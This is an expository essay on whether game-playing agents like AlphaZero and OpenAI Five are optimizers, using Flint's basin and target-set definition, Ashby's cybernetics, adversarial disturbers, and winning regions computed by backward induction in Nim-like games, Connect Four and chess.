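# Winning positions as targets: game-playing agents against varied and adaptive opponents

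## What does it mean to say that a game-player steers towards winning?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or a competitive video game. People commonly describe strong agents as optimizers that pursue a win, or steer the game towards one. In a game with well-defined rules, everyone can agree on who has won, but it is less clear what "steering" means and whether the word still fits when an opponent is steering towards a different result.

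In computer science, an optimization algorithm searches a range of candidates for the one that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible, and returns that candidate or something near it. Alex Flint, a writer on AI alignment, wanted a definition of optimization that would also cover people building a house and a tree growing to full height. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a broad set of states into a much smaller one, even if it is disturbed along the way. The small set is the *target set*. The broad set, from which the system reaches the target set, is the *basin*, a term Flint borrows from dynamical systems. A *perturbation* is an outside change to the system's state while it runs.

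### Recovery from a disturbance

Flint's opening example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It keeps a guess, x, and adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible, since that expression is zero exactly when x² equals 2. On each pass, the program computes the slope of the expression, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x downhill by a thousandth of that slope. From a first guess of 1, x goes to 1.004, then to about 1.008, and keeps rising until it settles at 1.41421.

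Now suppose that someone opens a debugger halfway through and overwrites the guess with 5. Most programs would crash or print a wrong answer after a change like this. This one computes the slope at 5, moves downhill again, and given enough time prints the same digits as before. The change affects the intermediate guesses and the number of passes but not the final answer, which is why Flint considers the program an optimizing system.

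Flint takes the basin here to be every number the computer can represent, but the code he prints finds the positive square root of two from a smaller range of guesses. A negative guess usually converges to −1.41421, the other number whose square is two. A guess of exactly zero stays there because the slope is zero. Above about 22.4, each step moves the guess to the other side of zero and further away from it, so the numbers grow without limit. These failures are consistent with Flint's definition, since he holds that every basin has an edge, but finding the edge of this one takes a calculation.

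Many systems fail the test. If one moving billiard ball is knocked aside, the balls come to rest in a new arrangement, so there is effectively no target set. A bottle cap keeps water inside a bottle but never brings back a molecule that has escaped, so its basin is no bigger than its target. A ball in a valley passes weakly, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes but a barrier across the slope stops it. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot lifts the ball over the barrier, so the ball and robot together survive disturbances that the ball alone does not. On this account, optimization comes in degrees, according to how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be.

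A reviewer commenting on the essay raised two objections that matter for games. The first is that the clause about perturbations is redundant. If a push leaves the system inside its basin, the system will by definition reach the target, and mathematicians already call such a target an attractor. This seems right for a single push, but it is much less obviously right for pushes that never stop, because which states lead to the target then depends on the later pushes. The second objection is that an agent does more than steer one particular world. It can steer any of a class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, roughly as a chess player can play against a stranger.

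### Kasparov's unpredictable moves

Twelve years before Flint, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, used chess to make a related point. His essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) starts from a puzzle about Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Yudkowsky believes that Kasparov is a brilliant player, yet he cannot predict Kasparov's moves. If he imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", his best guess at the next move is whatever looks best to a weak player like himself, whether Kasparov or Mr. G is to play. The puzzle is what he expects to see that he would not expect if he thought the two men were equally good.

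He answers that he puts more probability on the game ending in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov, and less on a draw or a win for Mr. G. (He treats resigning as a move into a lost position.) So many positions count as wins for Kasparov that we can infer almost nothing from this prediction about where the pieces will stand, but a single game can prove it wrong.

Yudkowsky compares this with being driven to the airport by a friend in a city he does not know. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that they will arrive at the airport. If the friend had lived across town, every turn would have been different, and he would still have made the same prediction. Ordinary forecasting starts from the present and works forward step by step, as an astronomer does with the planets. Yudkowsky can predict the arrival without knowing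 the starting point or the turns, as long as he knows where the friend wants to go and that the friend is capable of getting there.

One reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path through the bumpers and still drops into the hole at the bottom, though gravity isn't intelligent. Another answered that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball ends, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out that he wins. That is true only of the poor odds a weak player would assign. Someone who knew the true odds of every move by both players in every position could compute the result of Kasparov's game too. Another comment gets closer to the difference by pointing out that water does not flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later, and chess players do something like that whenever they give up a piece for an attack. Another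 reader found the pattern familiar from engineering, since anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat without predicting when the heating will switch on.

The thermostat comparison brings Yudkowsky's example close to Flint's definition, and chess fits that definition better than most things do. In a sequel, *Aiming at the Target* (2008), Yudkowsky notes that a simple function sorts chess positions into wins for White, wins for Black and draws. Anyone who knows which colour Kasparov is playing therefore knows the class of positions he is aiming for, without the judgement needed to decide when a house is finished or a tree fully grown. The candidates for the target set are the finished games that Kasparov has won. The states are the positions of the game, of which there are about 10⁴⁷ according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Strictly, a state must also include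 some of the game's history, because a position that repeats three times can end the game in a draw. The disturbances are the opponent's moves. Each one leaves Kasparov in a position he did not choose, yet against most people he still ends up in the same small class of outcomes.

The phrase "against most people" limits that claim, since Mr. G is by design a weaker player than Kasparov. Yudkowsky allows in the sequel that a powerful enemy may force a bad result on an intelligent agent, and says he would then expect only that the more intelligent agent would lose less badly. That is a weaker prediction than the one about arriving at the airport.

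### Two trained players

Researchers can run a program a thousand times from chosen positions, which they can't do with Kasparov. Two programs from 2017 to 2019 have published records detailed enough to be useful here.

AlphaZero, introduced by the AI company DeepMind in December 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a number, v, that estimates the result of the game from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The search then tries out lines of play from the current position, mostly exploring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. In a match, the program plays the move that the search visited most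 often.

The network begins with random settings and improves through *self-play*, which means that an agent learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaZero plays both sides, and the rules give the finished game a score z of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here p stands for the network's move probabilities and π for the search's. Reducing the first term brings the predicted result closer to the real one. Reducing the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's, which are better informed. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. Winning enters the formula only through z. For chess, 44 million games and nine hours of training were enough.

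In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report fuller tests in which the program played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program that human experts had built and tuned by hand. AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. The 2017 experiments had also included 100-game matches from each of the twelve most popular human openings, which is roughly like setting Flint's ball down at different points in the valley, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from all of them. The other 839 of the 1,000 games were draws. Experts generally believe that chess played perfectly is a draw, so AlphaZero may have had no way to win many of these, but a game between the two programs still usually ended outside the set of AlphaZero's wins.

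OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five each defend a base, and the first to destroy the main building in the other's base wins. A game lasts about 45 minutes and takes some 20,000 decisions, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Five copies of one network control the five characters (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The network's *policy*, the rule by which an agent picks its move in each situation, maps what the team has observed so far directly to the probability of each action, without any search during play. The system trained from June 2018 to April 2019, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It was rewarded for winning and also for things like gathering resources. The engineers wrote some decisions by hand, such as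 the order in which characters buy items, and limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0, and later that month it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

AI has advanced considerably since then, but both systems remain relevant. *Learning to Play* still treats AlphaZero as the first proof that a game program could be both general and strong.

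### An opponent who schemes

It is not obvious that the word "perturbation" should cover both the bumps that Flint's ball meets and a chess player's opponent, who wants the opposite result. The disturbances in Flint's examples are a moved wall, a sawn-off branch and an overwritten number. None of them is chosen to do the most harm, and none is replaced by a more effective one when it fails.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, drew this distinction more than sixty years before AlphaZero. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) pictures the scientist as playing a game against disorder and asks which of two devils is the opponent. He names them after the Manichaeans, who believed evil was a power at war with good, and Augustine, who believed it was only the absence of good. The Augustinian devil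 is the difficulty of the problem and the limits of the person working on it. It may take great effort to understand, but it does not change its behavior to confuse anyone. The Manichaean devil is determined to win. It bluffs, keeps its policy secret, and changes that policy when it notices that someone has begun to see through it.

Wiener thought that nature is of the Augustinian sort, resisting only passively, while an opponent in a game resists actively. A physicist can fail many times and still succeed later, because nature learns nothing in the meantime, so his work depends on his best moments. A chess player who slips once against an alert adversary may lose the game, and so he is "governed more by his worst moments than by his best moments". Wiener added that his own chess suffered badly from this. A commenter on *Aiming at the Target* made the same point about the winner. Kasparov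 will more probably beat an amateur through the amateur's blunder than through his own brilliance, and he can count on the blunder without knowing when it will come.

Wiener's Manichaean devil has two traits that can occur separately: it picks its disturbances to do harm, and it revises its methods based on what it has seen. An *adversarial disturbance* needs only the first. Stockfish chose every move against AlphaZero to make a win harder, but it did not study AlphaZero between games and return with a new plan. An *adaptive opponent*, such as a human professional preparing for a rematch, has both traits. Wiener also mentions a germ that mutates just as medicine seems to have beaten it. The germ changes in response to treatment as if deliberately, but without any intention.

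Choosing disturbances to do harm makes a large difference even without any learning, as Flint's square-root program shows. In one version, the guess starts at 1, and after every pass a coin toss decides whether to add or subtract 0.005. The guess still climbs to the square root of two and then wobbles there, typically within about 0.03 of the right value. The coin toss is a *passive disturbance*, one that does not depend on the program's goal. If a saboteur instead subtracts the same 0.005 every time, the guess falls a little on each pass, because the program never raises it by more than about 0.0044 while it is between zero and the square root of two. After roughly 800 passes the guess drops below zero, and from there the program itself carries it down towards the wrong root.

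Wiener warned scientists against treating nature as a cheat, since they would waste effort on tricks that nobody was going to play. A game-player does face real tricks, and the size of a disturbance is a poor guide to its danger. A beginner and a world champion choose from the same legal moves in any given position, and each changes the board by one move at a time. To say which disturbances a chess player can recover from, we have to say who chooses them, or else count the opponent as part of the system.

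## Is the opponent part of the system or a disturbance to it?

Flint's definition applies to whole physical systems. He wants the system to be closed and to contain both the thing being optimized and whatever optimizes it, so that nobody studies an inert part that something external is moving. In his example of building a house, he seals the builders, their food, the materials and the blueprint in a chamber. Someone from outside the system then enters at night and removes a few walls, and the builders, who are part of the system, replace them the next day.

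None of Flint's examples is a game, and a chess opponent could count as either part of the system or a disturbance from outside it. The opponent makes half the moves, as a builder might, but works against the result, as the visitor does. Whether a chess program has a target set depends partly on whether we include the opponent in the system.

### A fixed opponent inside the system

If the opponent's policy never changes, as when AlphaZero plays a single version of Stockfish, the board and the two players form a closed system that runs by itself from any position until the game ends. Flint's definition applies to this system without adjustment, and a researcher can test the system by starting games from a thousand positions and recording where they finish.

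W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, applied this approach to a mouse escaping from a cat in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He lists the mouse's possible states, marks some of them as "living mouse", and represents the cat as an operation, C, that turns each state into another. The mouse always survives if C turns every living state into another living state. Mathematicians call such a set of states stable.

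But a different cat is a different operation, and each pairing of chess players likewise has its own tendencies. AlphaZero and a beginner tend towards positions that AlphaZero has won. AlphaZero and Stockfish usually drew, so if we infer the target from behavior, that system's target is mostly draws. AlphaZero and a much stronger program would tend towards AlphaZero's losses. AlphaZero chooses its moves by the same rule in every case, and none of these targets belongs to AlphaZero alone.

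It also becomes hard to say which player is responsible for the result. If one player resigns at the first opportunity, the pair moves reliably from almost any position to a win for the other side, even if the other side plays terribly. Flint accepts this sort of consequence because he thinks the question of which part does the optimizing often has no answer, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. That seems reasonable for a tree, but people who call AlphaZero an optimizer mean to say something about AlphaZero. *Defining optimization*, a research group's web page about the problem, lists the related difficulty that one could declare any outcome to be what the system was optimizing for. Reading off a new target for every pairing comes uncomfortably close to doing this. The group doesn't consider the difficulty a serious challenge, but it does expect a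 good definition to deal with it.

### An opponent outside the system

We could instead put the agent and the board inside the system and leave the opponent outside. The opponent's moves are then disturbances, like the number someone typed into Flint's debugger. AlphaZero has one candidate target whoever it plays, which is its own wins, and we can compare agents by the range of opponents they withstand. This view is closest to how people usually talk about chess and to Yudkowsky's prediction about Kasparov.

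One drawback is that there is no undisturbed run to compare with. Flint's square-root program finishes whether or not anyone disturbs it, and we recognize its recovery by comparing the two runs. Without an opponent, a chess game stops after one move. If we broke the rules and let Black pass every turn, White could give checkmate in four moves, but we would learn very little about how well White plays.

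Another drawback of treating the opponent as a disturbance is that the disturbances depend on the agent. A good deal of chess skill lies in steering an opponent towards a mistake, for example by setting a trap, whereas wind can't be trapped. The agent therefore has some control over its own disturbances, even though they are supposed to come from outside the system.

Whether something counts as a disturbance also depends on the target. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after something knocks it into a new one. A reader of his essay posted comments from a colleague at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, who pointed out that atmospheric drag and the pressure of sunlight gradually bring satellites down. If the target is a scorched pile of junk on the Earth's surface, drag is part of the optimizing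 system and a thruster that corrects the orbit is a perturbation. These roles reverse if the target is the original orbit, even though the satellite behaves the same way.

In chess, too, the choice of target determines which player is the disturbance. If the target is a win for White, the disturbance is Black. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) similarly defines "disturbers" as whatever tends to drive outcomes out of a set G of good outcomes. For an airport's control tower, these include snow and mechanical emergencies. Ashby's earlier book also defines a disturbance by its role, and allows an analyst to redraw the system's boundary when a first attempt doesn't fit. But he warns that thinking about a disturbance differently doesn't get rid of it, so Black is just as hard to beat if we call it part of the system.

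### Two optimizers with opposed targets

A more even-handed description puts both players inside the system and gives each its own target. Ashby uses this description when he discusses chess. In his vocabulary, a regulator is anything that keeps outcomes within an acceptable range despite disturbances, as a thermostat does for temperature. He pictures a game as several regulators, each pursuing its own goal and competing through the machinery that connects them. He admits that he had not explicitly considered such competition earlier in the book.

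Treating both players as optimizers is probably the most accurate picture of a chess game, and game theory starts from it. But Flint's definition concerns where a whole system goes, and a game has only one result. White's wins and Black's wins don't overlap, so at least one player misses its target in every game. If an optimizer has to reach its target despite the other player, two perfect players can't both be optimizers from the same position. If perfect chess is a draw, neither is an optimizer from the opening position. A player could then stop being an optimizer because its opponent had improved, which would be strange.

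We can avoid this result by considering how each player does against other opponents. Another reader of Flint's essay proposed that an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns that environment into an optimizing system for the task's target. AlphaZero and an amateur together form a system that reliably produces wins for AlphaZero's side, which would not happen if a second amateur took AlphaZero's place. We can therefore attribute the difference to AlphaZero without requiring it to beat every opponent.

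But the environment in this proposal includes the opponent, so we still have to specify which opponents count. This is a reason to leave the opponent outside the system, despite the drawbacks. Flint's definition already refers to perturbations, so we can specify the opponents there without changing the agent's target.

### Pushes that stop and pushes that continue

We can use a very small game to test the reviewer's objection that the clause about perturbations is redundant as long as the system stays inside its basin.

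A token stands at position n on a numbered line. Each round, the agent moves it one step towards 0, and the game ends if it gets there. Otherwise, a disturber may push it back one step. If the disturber never pushes, the token reaches 0 in n rounds from any starting point, so the basin is the whole line.

If the disturber can push only a limited number of times, the reviewer is right. Each push delays the agent by one round, so a token pushed k times arrives in n + k rounds.

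Now suppose that the disturber tosses a coin each round and pushes on heads. The agent needs two rounds on average to gain a step, except for the last step, which the disturber cannot undo. From position n, the token therefore takes 2(n − 1) + 1 = 2n − 1 rounds on average, or 19 from position 10. If the disturber pushes with a probability of 99%, the token still arrives, after an average of 901 rounds.

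If the disturber pushes every round, a token that starts at 1 arrives immediately, but a token that starts anywhere above 1 never arrives, because it finishes each round where it began. It never leaves the original basin, and no single push is larger than the ones it recovered from before. The clause about perturbations is therefore redundant only when the pushes stop. Chess opponents are like pushes that continue, because they reply to every move until the game is over.

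A defender of the reviewer could answer that a push in every round becomes part of the law by which the token moves and is no longer a perturbation. Under the new law, the basin is just positions 0 and 1. This is consistent, but it is the same step as putting a fixed opponent inside the system, and it leads to a separate basin for every disturber. Ashby keeps track of them more tidily by allowing the starting state to count as one component of the disturbance, since the regulator has to cope with both. For chess, we would then ask which combinations of position and opponent end in a win, rather than which positions do.

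### What the disturber can see and know

Disturbers need no skill to push every time, but in most games the harm they can do depends on how well they aim, which depends on what they can see and what they know about the agent.

To compare different kinds of disturber, we can give the token two lanes. Each round, the agent chooses the left or right lane and the disturber blocks one of them. The token stays where it is if the agent chose the blocked lane, and otherwise advances one step. One agent takes the left lane in odd rounds and the right lane in even rounds. Another chooses by tossing a fair coin every round. Both start with the token at position 10.

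| Disturber | How it picks a lane to block | Agent that alternates lanes | Agent that tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Tosses a coin of its own | Arrives in 20 rounds on average | Arrives in 20 rounds on average |
| Worst case fixed in advance | Follows the most harmful list that anyone could write before the game | Never arrives | Arrives in 20 rounds on average |
| Reacting to each move | Sees the agent's lane, then blocks it | Never arrives | Never arrives |
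| Knowing the policy | Knows the agent's rule, but blocks before seeing the lane | Never arrives | Arrives in 20 rounds on average |
| Learning across games | Studies earlier games, and blocks before seeing the lane | Arrives until the disturber spots the pattern, then never | Arrives in 20 rounds on average |

Against the alternating agent, the fixed list "left, right, left, right" does as much damage as a disturber who watches every move. There is such a list for every deterministic agent, meaning one that always does the same thing in the same circumstances. If we record the moves of the most harmful reacting disturber in a game against such an agent, replaying them from the same starting point produces the same game, because the agent responds as it did before. The worst list is therefore at least as harmful as the worst reacting disturber. It can't be more harmful, because a reacting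 disturber can ignore what it sees and follow the list.

If a chess program always answers the same sequence of moves in the same way, someone who has beaten it once can win again by repeating their moves. This may not work against an agent that makes random choices, because a list of moves written in advance can't take account of how those choices turn out. An opponent who sees the result of each choice before replying therefore has an advantage over one who must plan every move before the game.

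A mathematician can define the worst case as the most harmful of all possible lists, but a real opponent has to find that list. An opponent who knows the agent's fixed policy can work out the *best response*, the policy that does best against it. An opponent who learns across games may take longer to find the best response, but can keep up when the agent changes its policy and knowledge of the old one becomes outdated. This learning opponent most resembles Wiener's Manichaean devil.

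Even fully knowing the coin-tossing agent's policy does not help against it, because the policy doesn't reveal which lane the agent will choose next. Wiener takes a similar explanation of bluffing in poker from the mathematician John von Neumann. Players bluff partly to win the hand, but also so that opponents can never rule out a bluff. Randomizing helps less in chess, because the opponent sees each move before replying. There it mainly protects a player against an opponent's preparation before the game.

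### How many replies an agent needs

Seeing the disturbance in time can also help the agent. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell blunts every blow in the same way, with a fencer without armor, who has to watch the opponent closely and parry each attack with a suitable answer. Ashby then uses a game between a disturber, D, and a regulator, R, to work out how many answers R must have.

D picks a row of a table. R sees which row it is and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. R wins if the letter is a. The blog post *Forgetfulness Of Purpose • 5* (2015) reproduces Ashby's first table:

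| | R picks α | R picks β | R picks γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D picks 1** | b | a | c |
| **D picks 2** | a | c | b |
| **D picks 3** | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force b or c every time, so R has complete control over the outcome.

In this table, no letter appears twice in the same column. If we add a fourth row under the same rule, it can hold only new letters, because every column already contains a, b and c. D then wins by picking that row. To get the same outcome from every row, R has to use a different column each time, and there are only three columns.

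Ashby calls the general result the law of requisite variety. If D has r options, R has c options and no column repeats an outcome, then R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. With variety measured in logarithms, this becomes

V(outcome) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

or, in Ashby's words, "only variety can destroy variety". He points out that this is a fact about rectangular tables, so no new machine or experiment could overturn it.

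The agent on the line illustrates the law. It can only move one step, so the disturber's two options, pushing and not pushing, always lead to two different positions at the end of the round. This changes if the agent can also take a double step whenever the disturber pushed in the previous round. Against a disturber who pushes every time, the token then stays where it is in the first round and moves one step closer to 0 in each later round, until a double step takes it from 2 to 0. It arrives in n rounds, as it would if nobody had pushed, and the one added option restores the whole basin.

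Applied directly to chess, the law gives almost no information, even though both sides have an enormous variety of plans. A chess game has only three possible results, so the same result must appear many times in a column. Ashby covers this case by letting each outcome appear up to k times in a column, which lowers the minimum variety by log k. In chess, k must be at least a third of the number of rows, so the minimum falls to zero as soon as R has three options. The law therefore cannot be used to show that a chess program has too few replies to win. It sets a stronger limit on finer targets, such as bringing about one exact position.

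Ashby's measure of success does apply to games. He argues that a good regulator prevents information about the disturbance from reaching the outcome. For example, passengers with a good pilot can't tell from the plane's motion whether it is gusty outside. By this standard, a perfectly successful game-player would win every game, so nobody could tell from the results which opponents had been strong.

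### Definitions that include an adversary

Researchers still have no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, according to *Defining optimization*. But some recent work defines what it means to withstand an adversary, and these definitions differ mainly in which adversaries they cover.

*Shielded Analysis* (2026) comes closest to a basin with an opponent built in. It models a system as a game between a defender and an attacker. The reference example has 150,000 states, and 100,000 of them already violate what the defender is trying to protect. The analysis works backwards from these, adding states from which the attacker can force a violation until none are left. This takes four rounds and adds 26,270 states, more than half of the 50,000 that were not violations themselves. The remaining 23,730, about 16% of the total, are the defender's *winning region*, from which the defender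 can prevent a violation against every attacker who satisfies the stated assumptions. The defender's task is to stay out of bad states rather than to reach good ones, which makes it more like Flint's bottle cap than his ball in a valley. However, game theorists use a similar backward calculation to find the positions from which a player can force a win.

The adversary in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) is much weaker. It can replace one state with another only if the best action is the same in both. This may be a sensible way to model a corrupted camera image, where small errors shouldn't change the robot's best action, but it poorly describes a chess opponent, who tries to reach positions where the agent's usual good moves no longer work.

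*Robust Constraint*, an undated draft, goes to the other extreme. It defines robustness by the worst state the system could possibly be in after a given number of steps, and leaves interaction with an environment as a possible extension. When the disturber tosses a coin, the token might be pushed in every round, so after any number of rounds it might still be at its starting position. A token that starts above 1 therefore fails this test, even though it arrives with probability 1. Because the definition considers only what is possible, it treats an unlucky run of coin tosses the same as a determined opponent.

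One way to separate them appears in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which considers attacks on AI systems in finance. Analysts in that field often look for the scenario, Q, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

expected harm under Q − α(Q)

The penalty α(Q) usually reflects how improbable the scenario is, so an unlikely event counts for less than a likely one. The 2026 work argues that this is the wrong penalty when an attacker chooses the scenario, because an attacker can cause events that would almost never happen by chance. It instead bases α(Q) on the effort and sophistication the attack would require and the attacker's risk of detection. In chess, every legal move is equally easy to play, and most of the effort goes into finding the right one. A winning reply that few grandmasters would notice is hard for a human opponent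 to find, but a strong chess engine may find it in seconds.

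## Do winning positions form a target set with a basin?

One way to define a basin for a game is to count only the positions from which the agent can win against every possible opponent, since an opponent may find even the hardest reply. These positions make up the agent's winning region. The region has an exact definition in any game with finitely many positions and no chance events, where the players take turns and see the whole board. For small games, a computer can list all the positions in the region.

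### Working backwards from the finished games

The calculation starts with the target set, the finished games that the agent has won, and adds unfinished positions by two rules:

- On the agent's turn, a position joins the set if *some* legal move leads into the set.
- On the opponent's turn, a position joins the set if *every* legal move leads into the set.

The computer repeats these rules until a pass adds no positions. The agent can force a win from any position in the final set. From any position outside it, the agent has no move that leads in on its turn, and the opponent has at least one that stays out on its own turn, so the opponent can keep the game outside the set until it ends.

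An ordinary basin needs only one membership rule. In Flint's square-root program, each guess has exactly one next guess and belongs to the basin if that next guess does. A game position can have several next positions, so the rule depends on whose turn it is. The position belongs to the basin if some next position does when the agent is choosing, or if every next position does when the opponent is. Extra legal moves can therefore only enlarge the agent's winning region if they are the agent's, and only shrink it if they are the opponent's.

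A simple game shows the full calculation. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A position consists of the size of the heap and whose turn it is. The agent's target is an empty heap on the opponent's turn.

If one, two or three counters remain on the agent's turn, it can take them all, so these positions join the set by the "some" rule. If four remain on the opponent's turn, the opponent has to leave one, two or three, which are already in the set, so this position joins by the "every" rule. From five, six or seven, the agent can leave four. From eight, the opponent has to leave five, six or seven, and the same pattern continues for larger heaps. The agent answers a take of t counters by taking 4 − t, so each exchange removes four. A player facing a number that isn't a multiple of four can take the remainder after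 division by four and leave a multiple of four. The player to move therefore loses exactly when the heap is a multiple of four.

| Counters in the heap | Agent to move | Opponent to move |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | Agent wins in 1 move | Opponent wins in 1 move |
| 4 | Opponent wins in 2 | Agent wins in 2 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | Agent wins in 3 | Opponent wins in 3 |
| 8 | Opponent wins in 4 | Agent wins in 4 |
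| 9, 10 or 11 | Agent wins in 5 | Opponent wins in 5 |
| 12 | Opponent wins in 6 | Agent wins in 6 |

Heaps of 1 to 12 with either player to move give 24 positions. The agent's winning region contains 12 of them, nine on its own turn and three on the opponent's. The other 12 are in the opponent's winning region.

Connect Four has a similar imbalance between the player to move and the other player. Players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) computes the value of every position that legal play can produce. After two discs, when it is the first player's turn, the first player can force a win in 27 of 49 positions. After three discs, when it is the second player's turn, the first player can force a win in only 35 of 238. The share rises to 690 of 1,120 after the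 fourth disc and drops to 1,080 of 4,263 after the fifth. Many of these positions come from moves that no sensible player would make, so the shares don't measure anyone's chances in a real game.

### Distance to win

The numbers of moves in the table are distances to win. They count both players' moves, on the assumption that the winner hurries and the loser delays as long as possible. If d(p) is the distance from position p, and p′ stands for the positions that one move can reach, then

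- d(p) = 0 if the agent has already won
- d(p) = 1 + the smallest d(p′) in the winning region, on the agent's turn
- d(p) = 1 + the largest d(p′), on the opponent's turn

An agent that always moves to the position with the smallest distance to a win lowers that distance by exactly one. The opponent's reply lowers it by at least one more, because the distance already assumes that the opponent delays as long as possible. Each full exchange therefore brings the agent at least two moves closer, whatever the opponent does. Since the distance is a whole number that can't fall below zero, the agent eventually wins.

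For example, suppose the opponent faces 12 counters, a distance of 6. The opponent takes one, leaving 11 and a distance of 5, and the agent takes three, leaving 8 and a distance of 4. If the opponent then takes three and the agent takes one, 4 counters remain and the distance is 2. The opponent can't delay the loss in this game, since every reply lowers the distance by exactly one. In chess, a losing player usually has some moves that delay the loss longer than others.

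Stability theory, which studies whether systems settle down, has a tool for the same job. A *Lyapunov function* assigns every state a number that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and falling as the system runs. With a suitable function, a mathematician can prove that the system approaches its target without calculating its path. For Flint's program, (x² − 2)² works. It falls on every pass from any guess that leads to one of the two square roots.

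An opponent's legal move can never raise the distance to win, so a perfect player inside its winning region never has to recover from one. This matters for a definition based on recovery. The square-root program, by contrast, does have to recover when someone overwrites its guess with a worse one, because (x² − 2)² rises and the program has to bring it down again. Only an agent's own mistake or a disturbance outside the rules can set it back in a game it is winning. For example, if the opponent faces 12 counters and cheats by taking four, the agent is left with eight and is losing.

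In some games, an agent can stay inside the winning region without ever winning. A chess player with a won endgame could shuffle pieces back and forth indefinitely without giving checkmate. Requiring the player to keep reducing the distance to a win prevents this. Connect Four doesn't have this problem because every move fills a space, so a player who keeps to winning positions has to win before the board is full.

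Progress can be measured in more than one way. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, use "depth to mate", the distance defined above. Lichess' *Op1*, an article by the free chess site about its newest endgame database, explains an alternative called "depth to conversion". This is the number of moves to checkmate or to a capture or pawn promotion that keeps the win. The count can go up again after a capture, but the number of possible captures and promotions is limited, so the winner still reaches checkmate eventually. The best move can depend on which measure is used. In one position a queen can force mate in two moves, but minimizing depth to conversion means taking a rook first and mating in three.

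Chess also has a fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. In some seven-piece endgames, the winning side needs more than 500 moves before the first capture or pawn move. These positions are in the winning region only if we ignore the rule. Under the rule, the state has to include the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because an arrangement of pieces that is a win when the count is low may be a draw when it is near fifty.

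### Zermelo's theorem

We can run the backward calculation once for each player. No position can be in both winning regions, since the two players can't both force a win. In any position in neither region, each player can stop the other from winning. So there are three kinds of position: those where one player can force a win, those where the other can, and those where both can force at least a draw. This is the modern form of a theorem named after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913.

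Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, writes the same idea as a formula for the value V of a position p. If we score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 for the player whose turn it is, then

- V(p) = the result, if the game is over
- V(p) = the largest −V(p′) among the positions p′ that one move can reach, otherwise

The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the other player, whose gain is the first player's loss.

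Every chess position therefore has a value, whether or not anyone has worked it out. The winning region depends only on the rules of the game, so a player can be in it and still fail to win. Lichess gives an example from a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, two of the best players in the world at the time. White had a forced win at one point, according to the site's database, but the game ended in a draw.

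The theorem also implies that in these games, if an agent can beat each opponent with a policy made for that opponent, it has a single policy that beats them all. If it had no such policy, the position would be outside the winning region, and the opponent would have one policy that stops all of the agent's policies. A perfect player in the winning region therefore doesn't need to know who it is facing. Although each disturber has its own basin, the winning region is a basin that works against all of them at once.

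Zermelo's theorem does not show which of the three kinds a given position is, or how likely a real player is to win from a drawn one. That likelihood depends on both players' mistakes.

### Winning and not losing

In a game with draws, "win" and "do not lose" are different targets, and each has its own region. The "do not lose" region is every position outside the opponent's winning region. A computer finds it by working backwards from the agent's losses and removing every position from which the opponent can force a loss. *Shielded Analysis* finds its defender's safe states the same way.

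In Connect Four, the first player's winning region can be much smaller than the "do not lose" region. By Böck's count, one of the first player's seven opening moves keeps a forced win, two lead to a draw and four lose against perfect replies. The winning move is the center column, and the columns on either side of it draw. After the first disc, the winning region therefore has one position out of seven and the "do not lose" region has three. After eight discs, the first player can force a win in 124,624 of 184,275 positions and can hold a draw in another 14,676.

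A player with the target "do not lose" tries to stay in a set of positions, so it looks like Flint's bottle cap. *The ground of optimization* excludes the cap because its target is no smaller than its basin and nothing brings back an escaped molecule. Both reasons seem to apply to a player defending a draw, because it wants to stay in the set it is already in and can't return from a lost position unless the opponent makes a mistake.

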